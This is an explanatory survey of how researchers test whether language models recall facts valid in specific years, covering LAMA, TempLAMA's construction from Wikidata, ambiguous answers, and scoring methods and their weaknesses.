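# Testing whether language models know which fact held in which year

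## What does it mean to know which fact held in which year?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and it picks up many facts in the process. Some of these never change, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. Many others hold only for a time, because players change clubs and countries change governments. The sentence "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" has no single right ending unless a year is given. Ronaldo, a Portuguese footballer, played for Real Madrid in 2012 and for Juventus in 2019, and in early December 2026 he was still scoring for the Saudi club Al Nassr, according to The National's match report *SPL* (2026).

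A model's training text may well have included all of these clubs next to Ronaldo's name. But to know the dated fact, the model has to complete the sentence with Real Madrid when the year is 2012 but not when it is 2019. Researchers mostly test this with cloze queries (sentences with a blank that the model must fill) that state the year for which the answer must be right.

### How a language model fills a blank

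Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. To fill a position in a text, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into token probabilities, which add up to 1. A model's answer to a cloze query is usually the token with the highest probability or, for longer answers, the string produced by repeatedly choosing the most likely token.

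There are two main ways of training a model to make such predictions. An autoregressive language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A masked language model learns to fill in words that its trainers have hidden, and it uses the text on both sides of the gap. For position $i$ it estimates

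$$p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1},w_{i+1},\dots,w_N)$$

Dated questions have to be worded differently for masked models like BERT than for autoregressive models, which are behind nearly all of today's chatbots. In "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___ in 2012" the year comes after the blank, where a masked model can use it but an autoregressive model cannot, so the tester has to move the year to the front. A query like "___ is the head coach of Real Madrid" is harder still for an autoregressive model, because no text comes before the blank. T5, a Google model that researchers used for much of the early work on dated facts, falls between the two types. It reads the whole sentence, including the blank, and then writes the missing words from left to right, so its answers can run to several tokens.

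Because of this difference, tests designed for one kind of model did not work on the other. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) replaced the blank with complete statements, one for each candidate answer. Only one statement was true, and the test checked whether the model gave it the highest likelihood. Both kinds of model can score a complete statement, so *BEAR* could compare 22 models on the same facts. The task is somewhat different, though, because the model picks an answer from a list instead of producing one.

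### Answering from memory

Training adjusts a language model's weights (the numbers inside the network, also known as parameters) until the tokens that occur in the text get high probabilities. Whatever the model retains about Ronaldo is spread over those weights, not stored in a table where it can be looked up. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, called answering from the weights alone, with no documents and no search, "closed-book question answering" and likened it to taking a closed-book exam. They trained T5 further on questions and answers and found that larger versions did much better. On a set of quiz questions, the version with 220 million parameters got 29.1% right and the version with 11 billion got 50.1%.

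*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) offers fairly direct evidence that closed-book scores reflect what was in the training text. It compares small models trained on ordinary text with "knowledgeless" counterparts, whose developers anonymised the training text first. On LAMA, a fact-recall test explained below, the ordinary models scored between 12.5% and 40.3%, and the knowledgeless ones scored between 0.7% and 3.9%.

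A model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training text. T5's developers extracted its web text in April 2019, so its weights cannot hold Ronaldo's return to Manchester United in 2021. A model can still correctly answer a closed-book question about a later year, but only if the situation has not changed since the cutoff or the model makes a lucky guess.

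Roberts and colleagues also ran into the problem of time, though they were not looking for it. They reviewed 150 of T5's answers that had been automatically marked wrong, and found 17 where the question had no definite answer without knowing the exact time or article it referred to. One question asked for the secretary of state for Northern Ireland. T5 answered James Brokenshire, but the answer key had Karen Bradley, who succeeded him in January 2018. Both had held the post, and the question did not specify a year.

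A wrong answer also does not show that the fact is missing from the weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that a model has encoded from facts that it knows. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually reproduce it in at least one context that closely resembles the original Wikipedia passage, and as known only if the model usually answers all four of their differently worded questions about it correctly. On their 2,150 facts, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98%, yet without thinking (working through intermediate steps before answering) they failed to recall 25–33%. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues tested only facts that do not change, so these figures may not carry over to dated facts, where a model must also keep several once-true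 answers apart.

### How Wikidata attaches dates to a fact

Most tests of dated facts draw on Wikidata, a free, collaboratively edited database that belongs to the same family of projects as Wikipedia. Wikidata stores a fact in three parts: a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Cristiano Ronaldo, member of sports team, Real Madrid). Editors can then add qualifiers, which are extra pairs of a property and a value. In the notation of Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, Ronaldo's years in Madrid look like this:

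(Cristiano Ronaldo, member of sports team, Real Madrid) [start time: 2009, end time: 2018]

The span between the two dates is the fact's validity period. Wikidata's glossary describes temporal qualifiers like these as marking a claim as valid within a specific time frame. The entry for Juventus runs from 2018 to 2021, so a question that gives only the year 2018 has two right answers.

Researchers who study dated facts often treat the date as part of the fact. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) writes a fact as four parts, $(a, s, r, o)$, where $a$ is the year, $s$ the subject, $r$ the relation and $o$ the object. Changing $a$ while keeping $s$ and $r$ fixed may change $o$.

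The dates themselves are patchier than the notation suggests. Falquet and Aljalbout counted about 1.6 billion statements in Wikidata at the start of 2025 and found that only about 20% carried a qualifier of any kind. Qualifiers that limit a statement to a certain time, place or part of the subject made up less than a tenth of all the qualifiers in use. A missing date can also mean quite different things:

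- The fact cannot change, such as the location of the 1969 Woodstock festival.
- The fact has held for the subject's whole life up to now, such as the Eiffel Tower's three floors.
- The fact holds now but did not always hold and may not last, such as the 900-metre thickness of the Aletsch Glacier in the Alps.

Nothing in the entry distinguishes these cases, so anyone who turns Wikidata into questions has to pick a reading.

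### The LAMA probe and its timeless facts

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known early test, the LAMA probe (for LAnguage Model Analysis), to measure how much a model retains from its training text with no further training. The paper defines knowledge purely by behaviour, so a model knows the fact (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it can fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___" with Florence. The test does not take into account when each fact held.

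Petroni and colleagues took facts from several sources, the largest being a set of 34,039 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations. They kept only facts whose object is a single token, which rules out an answer like "Real Madrid". For each relation they wrote one template by hand, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then filled in the subject and left the object blank. Every model ranked the same list of roughly 21,000 tokens, which all the models' vocabularies shared. The main score, precision at one, is the share of facts for which the model ranks the right token first, averaged over relations.

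The larger version of BERT did best, with 32.3% on the Wikidata facts. It scored 74.5% on relations that pair one subject with one object, such as a country and its capital, but only 24.3% on relations where both sides can have several partners, such as players and clubs. Petroni and colleagues considered these scores a lower bound, since a differently worded template might have produced the right answer.

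LAMA scores may also overstate what models know. Petroni and colleagues themselves pointed out that BERT might only have learned which names tend to appear together. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) argued in *KAMEL* that models do well on LAMA partly through educated guesses, and built a broader Wikidata test that includes answers of several tokens. The autoregressive models they tried reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap between the given and the right answers) of 52.9% on LAMA and 17.6% on the new test. These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the gap is better evidence of how forgiving LAMA is than of what current models know.

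Dated facts pose a more specific problem, as one of LAMA's own examples shows. For the query "Dani Alves plays with ___", LAMA counts Barcelona as the right answer. BERT's top guess was Santos, with a probability of about 9%, followed by Porto. But Alves, a Brazilian defender, had left Barcelona in 2016, three years before the probe came out. The query gives no year, so it doesn't specify whether the answer should be his current club or a former one.

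When a subject has several valid objects, LAMA's scoring rule (Petroni and colleagues) removes all of them except the one under test before ranking. Suppose that the facts include both Barcelona and Juventus for Alves. Each club is removed from the list when the other is tested, so a model that ranks these two clubs first and second, in either order, passes both times. This is fair for the languages a person speaks, because several answers are true at once. But a player's clubs mostly come one after another, so the rule does not penalize answers from the wrong year, which a test of dated facts has to detect. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) made this objection in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, writing that LAMA and the tests that followed it "consider all answers across time to be correct for a given query". In response, they built TempLAMA, a set of cloze queries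 that each come with a year.

### Recalling a fact, recalling its year, and reasoning about dates

It's easy to run together three abilities that all involve facts and time.

Recalling the object means naming the right object for a stated year, as in "In 2012, Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___." Recalling the year means naming the year of a stated fact, as in "Cristiano Ronaldo joined Juventus in ___." Date reasoning means working something out from dates, such as which of two events came first, how long something lasted, or what was true before or after something else.

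A model that can recall the object of a fact, such as Ronaldo's club in 2019, may not be able to recall the year, such as when he joined that club. LAMA gives an early hint of this. The larger version of BERT got 16.1% of people's birthplaces right but only 1.4% of their birth dates, which is less than the 1.9% a model could have scored by giving the same date every time. (Birth dates never change, so this doesn't directly test dated facts, and BERT is now a very old model.) The results of Calderon and colleagues suggest that the direction of a question still matters for much stronger models. Those models found it harder to give the subject of a fact than the object, even though they recognised the right answer equally well in multiple-choice versions.

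Date reasoning is a separate skill from both kinds of recall. When asked how many years Ronaldo spent at Real Madrid, a model that remembers 2009 and 2018 can still get the subtraction wrong, and a model that has never come across Ronaldo can answer correctly if the prompt supplies both dates. If a closed-book question needs both recall and reasoning, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. Dhingra and colleagues also tested their T5 models closed-book on CronQuestions, a set of 410,000 questions about time that draws on Wikidata, and the best model gave an exactly right answer only 5.8% of the time. We can't tell from this score alone whether the models lacked the facts or couldn't reason with them. TempLAMA tests only recall, and Dhingra and colleagues say they did not test expressions such as "before" and "during" or the ordering of events.

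The boundary between memory and date reasoning isn't always clear, though. A model may have read that Ronaldo joined Real Madrid in 2009 and left in 2018, but never have seen a sentence that places him there in 2012. To answer for 2012, it would have to infer that he was still there, so a question that looks like a plain test of memory would also require a little date reasoning.

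## How is a set of dated fill-in-the-blank questions built?

Dhingra and colleagues generated TempLAMA's questions from the validity periods of facts in Wikidata, not from dated sentences. A typical question is which club Ronaldo played for in 2012. Every year within a validity period can become a question, so it is easy to produce tens of thousands of them. However, any gap or oddity in Wikidata's dates ends up in the answer key.

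### From a Wikidata snapshot to 50,310 questions

Dhingra and colleagues built the set in six steps:

1. They took a snapshot of Wikidata from November 2020 and kept every fact that had a start or end date after 2010 and whose subject and object both had Wikipedia pages. This left about 482,000 facts.
2. Among these, they looked for pairs of a subject and a relation with several objects at different times, such as Ronaldo and "member of sports team".
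3. They chose the nine relations with the most subjects of this kind.
4. They wrote one template by hand for each relation.
5. They filled each template with the 1,000 most frequent subjects for that relation.
6. For each subject, they collected all the objects with their dates and wrote a separate question for every year in which an object was valid, from 2010 to 2020. If the periods of two objects overlapped, they accepted both.

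The result was 50,310 questions:

| Relation | Template ([S] = subject) | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| employer | [S] works for ___ | 9,049 |
| member of sports team | [S] plays for ___ | 9,033 |
| position held | [S] holds the position of ___ | 7,343 |
| political party | [S] is a member of the ___ | 7,324 |
| head coach | ___ is the head coach of [S] | 4,886 |
| chairperson | ___ is the chair of [S] | 4,190 |
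| head of government | ___ is the head of the government of [S] | 4,125 |
| owned by | [S] is owned by ___ | 2,688 |
| educated at | [S] attended ___ | 1,672 |

The subject is a person in five of the nine relations, which account for about two thirds of the questions. For head coach, chairperson and head of government, the subject is a club, an organisation or a place, and the answer is a person. These three templates start with the blank, so anyone testing an autoregressive model has to reword or leave out about a quarter of the questions. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, for example, uses only questions of the form "In [year], [subject] [relation]", where the answer comes last.

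A single template per relation also fits some subjects badly. One of the questions is "Valentino Rossi plays for ___", though Rossi raced motorcycles. The word "attended" causes a different problem, because someone who graduated in 2012 has still attended that university in 2015, but the answer key lists the university only for the years of study.

### Ronaldo's clubs, year by year

Ronaldo's career illustrates these steps. His spell at Manchester United (2003–2009) is removed at the first step because both dates are too early. His spell at Real Madrid (2009–2018) is kept because of its end date, and his spell at Juventus because of its start date, 2018. A snapshot from November 2020 could not give the true end date for Juventus, since he left in 2021. Dhingra and colleagues still list Juventus as the right answer for 2019, so they evidently treated a fact without an end date as continuing.

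For a subject $s$, a relation $r$ and a stated year $t$, the accepted answers are all the objects whose validity period includes that year:

$$A(s,r,t)=\{\,o : \text{start}(o)\le t\le \text{end}(o)\,\}$$

Here start and end are whole years. In 2018, Real Madrid qualifies because 2009 ≤ 2018 ≤ 2018, and Juventus qualifies because its first year is 2018. For "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", the rows come out as follows:

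| Stated year | Accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2017 (eight questions) | Real Madrid |
| 2018 | Real Madrid, Juventus |
| 2019 and 2020 (two questions) | Juventus |

Ronaldo moved from Real Madrid to Juventus in July 2018, so each club is correct for about half of that year. The question gives no month, and Dhingra and colleagues score a model's answer against the closest accepted answer.

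### Why the split is by subject

Dhingra and colleagues used 70% of the questions for testing, 10% for validation (checking a model during development), and 20% for training. They included questions in training because a model may know the right club but write its name in the wrong form, such as "Liverpool" instead of "Liverpool F.C." The training data had only one TempLAMA question for every thousand masked sentences from news articles.

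No subject appears in more than one part of the dataset. Shuffling the individual questions instead might have let a model train on Ronaldo's club in 2012 and repeat the same answer for 2013 in the test. With the split by subject, a model has to get what it knows about a test subject from ordinary text. The same answer, such as Real Madrid, can still be right in both the training and the test questions, so a model could learn that a few big clubs are good guesses.

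Examples in the prompt can leak answers, just as training examples can. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* gives the model five completed examples before each question, none of which shares the question's year, subject or relation.

### Years with more than one right answer

Like the changeover year in Ronaldo's career, about 25.3% of TempLAMA's entries have more than one right answer, according to *TimelineQA* (Dumitru, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) reused the data to test whether AI agents retrieve the current version of a fact from their stored notes, and found that only 900 of 5,839 pairs of subject and relation had a single answer in every year.

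These figures are consistent. A pair has 8.6 yearly questions on average, so 25.3% is roughly two ambiguous years per pair. Most pairs have at least one such year because most involve a change, and a change in the middle of a year gives that year two right answers.

Pairs with no ambiguous year tend to be those whose answer changes between calendar years. For example, *Remember This Event That Year?* (2024) lists Rossi's TempLAMA answers as Yamaha in 2010, Ducati from 2011 and Yamaha again from 2013. Racing seasons fit within a calendar year, unlike European football seasons.

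Yearly questions can also give a lot of weight to a very short period. Real Madrid dismissed Rafael Benítez as head coach on 4 January 2016 and appointed Zinedine Zidane the same day. By TempLAMA's rule both names are right for 2016, although Benítez was in charge for only four days that year. Dhingra and colleagues left finer divisions, such as months, to future work. Finer dates may also affect how models answer. Orange, the French telecoms company, reports that in its TimeStress test a model may recognise a fact when the question says 2020 but fail when it says March 2020.

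Datasets that exclude ambiguous years differ in how much they discard. Murshed dropped every pair with at least one ambiguous year, then eight more whose answer never changed, which left 892 of the 5,839. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* drops only the ambiguous years. Murshed's rule would exclude Ronaldo entirely because of 2018, whereas the other rule would remove that year and could keep the remaining ten. Murshed's stricter filter gives cleaner questions but probably a less typical sample, since it favours jobs that change hands at New Year.

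A question can also have several right answers because people can hold several roles at once. Wikidata lists national teams under the same relation as clubs. For example, its entry for the Thai footballer Naruphol Ar-Romsawa has him at Muangthong United from 2010 to 2011 and in the Thai national team in 2010. None of the six steps removes national teams, so a national team should count as a right answer alongside the club if the player's spell with it started or ended after 2010.

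Under this condition, the first step should exclude Ronaldo's spell with Portugal, which neither began nor ended after 2010. He first played for the team in 2003 and was still playing for it in 2020. A model that answers "Portugal" for him in 2012 would then be marked wrong, but it would be marked right for naming the national team of a player who made his debut in 2011. The answer lists also don't distinguish between objects that held at the same time and objects that held one after the other.

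*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes a newer Wikidata benchmark of 8,746 records that avoids some of this by using stricter rules for choosing facts. It covers only relations assumed to have one holder at a time, which rules out offices shared by several people. It allows the dates of successive holders to be up to 60 days apart, because entries can be imprecise, and leaves out complicated handovers, such as those with caretakers or interim holders. These rules should reduce the number of ambiguous questions, but the error rate has not yet been measured because a manual check of 200 records was unfinished at the time of writing.

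Dumitru's questions ask for a person's whole career at once instead of one year at a time. For example, a question may ask for all the teams someone has played for, with the years for each. He took the answers from infoboxes, the summary panels on Wikipedia pages, for footballers, cricketers and political office-holders. For footballers he included youth, club and national sides. The 1,655 questions have an average of 8.6 answers each. A changeover year is no longer a problem, because an answer can list both a spell at Real Madrid that ended in 2018 and one at Juventus that started that year. But the model has to produce a complete list as well as recall the facts, so a low score is harder to interpret.

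### Missing dates and unclear names

When Wikidata gives an end date but no start date for a fact, Dhingra and colleagues assumed that the fact had been valid since the beginning of the period their questions cover. Janet Yellen, for example, chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2014 to 2018. If an editor had entered only the 2018 date, TempLAMA would accept her as the chair for every year from 2010, even though Ben Bernanke held the post until 2014. A model that always names Yellen would then be marked correct for several years when she was not the chair.

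Missing facts cause the opposite error, where a true answer counts as wrong. One of TempLAMA's questions asks which position Theresa May held in 2014, and the right answer is Home Secretary. She was also a member of parliament that year, but a model that answers "member of parliament" gets credit only if Wikidata's editors had entered and dated her seat, and if that position has its own Wikipedia page. The published counts cover only answers in the key, so it is hard to tell from them how common this problem is.

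Names can also make a question ambiguous. Dumitru found that about 7.9% of the questions use a one-word name for the subject, and gives the examples of "Xavi", and of "Ronaldo" alongside "Cristiano Ronaldo". A question about "Ronaldo" in 2010 could refer to the Brazilian striker, then at Corinthians, or to the Portuguese player at Real Madrid. A model could therefore answer about the wrong player even if it knows both careers.

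To trace the subjects back to Wikidata, Dumitru grouped the questions by wording, which gave 5,825 distinct questions. Murshed counted 5,839 pairs, and the difference of 14 may be because some subjects share a name and so produce identical questions. Dumitru then searched for each subject by name and checked that the relation and the answers matched. After a final check of names and aliases, 5,711 questions were left, so he could not confirm the subject's identity for about 2% of the questions. That is a small loss, but he could use the answers to identify the subjects, and a model doesn't have them.

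### Popular subjects, in English, up to 2020

TempLAMA favors well-known entities in two ways. It requires both subjects and objects to have Wikipedia pages, and it keeps only the 1,000 most frequent subjects for each relation. This limit has no effect on some relations. Nine relations with 1,000 subjects each would give 9,000 pairs, but Murshed counted 5,839, so several relations must have had fewer than 1,000 suitable subjects.

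Murshed describes the people and organisations in the set as skewed towards English-speaking countries, men, and the sport and politics of the Global North. Dhingra and colleagues expect models that answer from memory to retain mostly common facts about popular entities. A model will therefore probably score higher on TempLAMA than on questions about lesser-known politicians or clubs, though neither Murshed nor Dhingra and colleagues measured the difference.

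The questions are also only in English, and the names follow Wikidata's English labels, which keep foreign spellings, as in the Argentine footballer Juan Román Riquelme. Asking about the same facts in French or Thai might give quite different results, but TempLAMA doesn't test this.

The range of years is a more serious limit now than when the set came out. Dumitru criticised it for stopping at 2020 and for not reaching back before 2010. It misses Ronaldo's return to Manchester United in 2021 and his later move to Al Nassr. In principle, a model released in 2026 could know nothing about the years since 2020 and still get a perfect score. Even 2020 is incomplete, because the snapshot dates from that November and editors often enter changes late.

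### Dating a blank by when its subject first appeared

*Entity Cloze By Date* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead dates each question by when the thing it asks about came into existence. The aim was to test what models can infer about things that did not exist when the models were trained, such as a new product, a hurricane or a festival. The year determines which group a question belongs to, but does not appear in the question or change the answer.

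"Entity Cloze By Date: What LMs Know About Unseen Entities" started with Wikidata entries that had a date, such as a start time, an inception date or a date of discovery, and used the earliest one as the year of origin. It then took sentences from each entity's English Wikipedia article, as it stood in September 2021, and hid a few words in each. The article had to have at least 500 words, and the hidden words had to start within ten words after the entity's name, so that they were likely to relate to it. For example, in "mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram ___", the missing words are "DNA inside the cell". The set contains about 35,000 masked sentences about 2,106 entities that originated between 2017 and 2021, plus 8,000 about popular entities from any period.

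Because these blanks come from ordinary sentences and not from nine templates, they cover a much wider range of knowledge than TempLAMA's. But many wordings could fit a blank equally well, so it makes little sense to mark a single answer right or wrong. Onoe and colleagues instead measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the hidden words. For $n$ hidden tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and a surrounding text $x$, it is

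$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

To check that the blanks depended on the entity, they replaced its name with "the entity", and T5's median perplexity rose by 32.2%. This is decent evidence that the name matters, although, as they point out, the replacement also makes the sentence less natural.

They then compared perplexity with and without a definition of the entity, taken from the first sentence of its Wikipedia article. For T5, a definition lowered perplexity from 19.43 to 13.60 on entities from 2020 and 2021, which T5 could not have come across in training. On popular entities it fell only from 13.02 to 11.04, as one would expect if T5 already knew something about these older entities. But some of T5's gain came simply from having an extra sentence, because the definition of a random, unrelated entity also lowered its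 perplexity on the newest group, to 17.34. The evidence from GPT-Neo, an autoregressive model, is clearer. The right definition lowered its perplexity on the newest group from 33.36 to 22.33, and a random one raised it to 45.92. These models are now several years old.

Dating entities by origin has its own faults. Onoe and colleagues date RNA vaccines to 2020, but researchers had been testing them in people for years before that, so the training data of a 2019 model may well mention them. New entities also take time to reach Wikidata. Onoe and colleagues' set has 599 entities for 2017 but only 158 for 2021. TempLAMA's last year may have few questions for the same reason.

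Onoe and colleagues also argue that their dates are more faithful to the real world than those of TemporalWiki, another test, which is based on the differences between successive versions of Wikipedia and Wikidata. For example, an ancient queen first added to Wikidata in 2022 would count as new in TemporalWiki.

*Entity Cloze By Date* has no counterpart to TempLAMA's question about Ronaldo. A model could do very well on its blanks without being able to tell 2012 from 2019. Ronaldo could not be a subject either, because Onoe and colleagues excluded people. A person's birth year is easy to find, but it can come decades before anyone writes about them, and the researchers saw no reliable way to date when someone becomes well known.

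## How is an answer marked, and how much can a model score while ignoring the year?

Depending on how a test compares the model's answer with the accepted ones, "Liverpool" in place of "Liverpool F.C." may get full marks, no marks or two thirds of the marks. None of the common comparison rules checks whether the model used the stated year, so a model that ignores the year can still get a large share of the marks.

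### Partial credit for overlapping names

Dhingra and colleagues mark TempLAMA with token-level F1, which they compute in the same way as SQuAD, a widely used reading-comprehension test. The "tokens" here are ordinary words, not the pieces in a model's vocabulary. The scoring script first puts both answers into lower case and strips out punctuation and articles, so "F.C." becomes the single word "fc". It then counts the words that the two answers share. Precision $P$ is the fraction of the model's words that occur in the right answer, and recall $R$ is the fraction of the right answer's words that the model gave. F1 combines the two:

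$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2c}{m+g}$$

Here $c$ is the number of shared words, $m$ the number of words in the model's answer and $g$ the number in the right answer. "Liverpool" gets 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67 when the right answer is "Liverpool F.C." "Manchester City F.C." names the wrong club when the right answer is "Manchester United F.C.", but it also gets 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67.

Other ways of marking treat these answers differently:

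| Right answer | Model's answer | Exact match | Token-level F1 | Contains the right name or an alias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool F.C. | Liverpool | no | 0.67 | yes |
| Manchester United F.C. | Manchester City F.C. | no | 0.67 | no |
| Liverpool F.C. | Everton F.C. | no | 0.50 | no |
| Brexit Party | UK Independence Party | no | 0.40 | no |
| Real Madrid | Real Madrid and Juventus | no | 0.67 | yes |

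The fourth row comes from a real test, in which one of Dhingra and colleagues' models was asked for the British politician Nigel Farage's party in 2019 and named his previous one. This outdated answer earns 0.4 because both parties' names contain the word "party".

Partial credit can make up a good part of a score. On CronQuestions, one T5 model gave exactly the right answer 5.8% of the time but had an F1 of 12.9 out of 100. The difference includes right names in a shorter form and wrong names that share a word with the right answer, but these two figures aren't enough to tell how much each contributes.

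F1 is still in use, for example in *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026), which reports F1 scores for small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Other researchers check whether the model's output contains the right name. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* accepts either the name in the answer key or a listed alias, and matches whole words only. This fixes the first two rows of the table if "Liverpool" is a listed alias. But it could give full marks to a model that hedges by naming both of Ronaldo's clubs, whereas F1 would penalize the extra words.

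A second model can also mark the answers. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) gave a T5-based model the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and asked it whether the candidate was suitable. For each task, they compared this and other marking methods with human judgments and reported whichever agreed best. None of the methods, including the model-based ones, handled dates well, so they wrote their own date matcher. A containment check, for example, rejects "11th of November 1995" when the reference answer is "11-11-1995".

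### Ranked answers: top-k accuracy and Hit@k

When a model ranks a fixed list of candidates, as in LAMA, a tester can use top-k accuracy (Acc@k), which counts a query as correct if any right answer is among the model's $k$ highest-ranked candidates. LAMA's precision at one is the case $k=1$.

Acc@1 shows little about whether a model knows the other right answers. *Can Language Models Serve as Temporal Knowledge Bases?* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the physicist John Bardeen, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1956 and 1972. If a model asked for the year of his prize ranks 1956 first and 1972 hundredth, its Acc@1 is 1, the same as if it knew both years. Hit@k scores each right answer separately, so Hit@10 is 1 for 1956 and 0 for 1972, an average of 0.5.

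Zhao and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a masked language model derived from BERT, to memorize 2.48 million statements with one part hidden, then tested it on the same statements. Where a statement had one right answer, Acc@5 and Hit@5 were both 0.96. Where it had several, Acc@5 was 0.94 but Hit@5 was only 0.47. They concluded that the model had memorized one of the right answers and was much less confident in the rest. That seems plausible, but part of the drop may come from how Hit@5 is calculated. They hid subjects as well as objects, so one statement can have many right answers, such as everyone who played for a certain team in certain years. A query with ten right answers cannot score more than 0.5 on Hit@5.

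For dated facts, both measures have the same weakness as LAMA's scoring rule when $k$ is larger than 1. A model that always ranks Ronaldo's two clubs first and second passes in every year, so only the top-ranked answer can show whether the model changed its answer when it should have.

### Scoring the right answer by its probability

A tester can also skip the model's answer and measure how much probability the model assigns to the right one. For an autoregressive model, this just means adding up the log probabilities of successive tokens. A masked model has no such running total, so *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) uses the pseudo-log-likelihood. It hides each token of the sentence $W$ in turn, takes the log probability of that token given all the others, and adds these up:

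$$\text{PLL}(W)=\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},w_{t+1},\dots,w_N)$$

To score "Ronaldo plays for Juventus", the tester makes one copy of the sentence with "Ronaldo" hidden, another with "plays" hidden, and so on. The score is never above zero, and a higher score means the model gives the sentence a higher probability.

The method favors names that are easy to complete. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed that it inflates the scores of words that aren't in the model's vocabulary, because the model splits such a word into pieces and each piece is easy to guess when the others are visible. The paper proposes hiding the later pieces of the word as well, but this doesn't help with names made up of several words. In "United ___ women's national soccer team", almost any model would fill in "States", whether or not it knew who played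 for the team.

Averaging the tokens' log probabilities instead of adding them makes this worse. Wiland and colleagues compare "gift", a single token, with "souvenir", which BERT-style models split into "so", "uven" and "ir". The last piece is easy to predict, because there are few other ways to continue. Suppose a model gives "gift" a probability of 5%, and the three pieces of "souvenir" 0.2%, 30% and 99%. The log probability of "gift" is −3.0, and those of the pieces add up to −7.4, so "gift" is more likely. But the pieces average −2.5, which puts "souvenir" ahead. Wiland and colleagues recommend the sum for both kinds of model. They also found that scoring only the answer's tokens, which takes much less computing, worked significantly worse than scoring the whole statement.

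### What a model can earn without using the year

TempLAMA accepts both of Ronaldo's clubs for 2018, so a model that always answers "Real Madrid" is right in nine of the eleven years, or 82%, and one that always answers "Juventus" is right in three.

The same calculation works for any subject $s$ and relation $r$. If there are questions for $n$ different years, and $A(s,r,t)$ is the set of accepted answers for year $t$, the best score that a single unchanging answer can get is

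$$B(s,r)=\max_{o}\;\frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\,t : o\in A(s,r,t)\,\}\bigr|$$

I will call this the year-blind baseline, and it depends heavily on how long each answer stays correct. Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve until 2014, Janet Yellen from 2014 to 2018 and Jerome Powell from 2018, so no single name is right in more than five of the eleven years (45%). The baseline is even lower for a club that changes its head coach every season. A score of 60% would therefore be good on questions about the Federal Reserve chair but poor on questions about Ronaldo.

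Real models sometimes ignore the year. Wallat and colleagues asked a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, and it correctly answered Nawaz Sharif. It gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010.

They also measured the effect more broadly by deleting the year from 3,000 questions based on the archive of the *New York Times*. They tested six models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4. Without the year, each model still correctly answered between 51% and 61% of the questions it had answered correctly with it. Some questions concern a single event, such as what a particular aid bill was for, and have the same answer with or without a year, so the result doesn't mean that the models ignored the year in half of the questions. It suggests that a model can get many answers right on a set like this without tying anything to a date.

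#### Ways to take the year-blind marks out

The most direct remedy is to keep only the facts for which the model changes its answer with the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* keeps a subject-relation pair only if the model answers correctly for at least two years that have different correct answers. A model that always answers "Real Madrid" for Ronaldo fails this test, despite scoring 82%. A model that answers "Real Madrid" for 2012 and "Juventus" for 2019 passes, even if it gets several other years wrong.

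A model could still pass by luck. Each question has its own randomly drawn worked examples, which may change the model's answer from one year to the next even if it ignores the year. Suppose a model picked one of Ronaldo's two clubs at random each time. With 2018 left out as ambiguous, there are eight Real Madrid years and two Juventus years, so the model would be right at least once for each club about 75% of the time. Most of the paper's experiments therefore use a stricter check, which puts the same examples in two prompts, changes only the year, and drops the pair unless the model answers both correctly.

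The filter was designed for choosing facts to study inside a network, and it doesn't produce a score by itself. Models smaller than the ones used in that study, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered too few changing facts correctly to pass the filter.

Other tests build the safeguard into the question:

- *TiMoE* (2025) uses 10,063 multiple-choice questions covering 2013 to 2024, with wrong options that include the right answers for other years. A model can't find the answer just by ruling out implausible options. But the test has a question for each year, so a model that always picks the longest-lasting answer would still do well on facts like Ronaldo's club.
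- *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tells the model to give the month and year since which its answer has held, and a reply without a date fails the mark for time. This makes it much harder to score without knowing any dates. It also fails a model that knows the right club but not when the player joined, which is a different ability.
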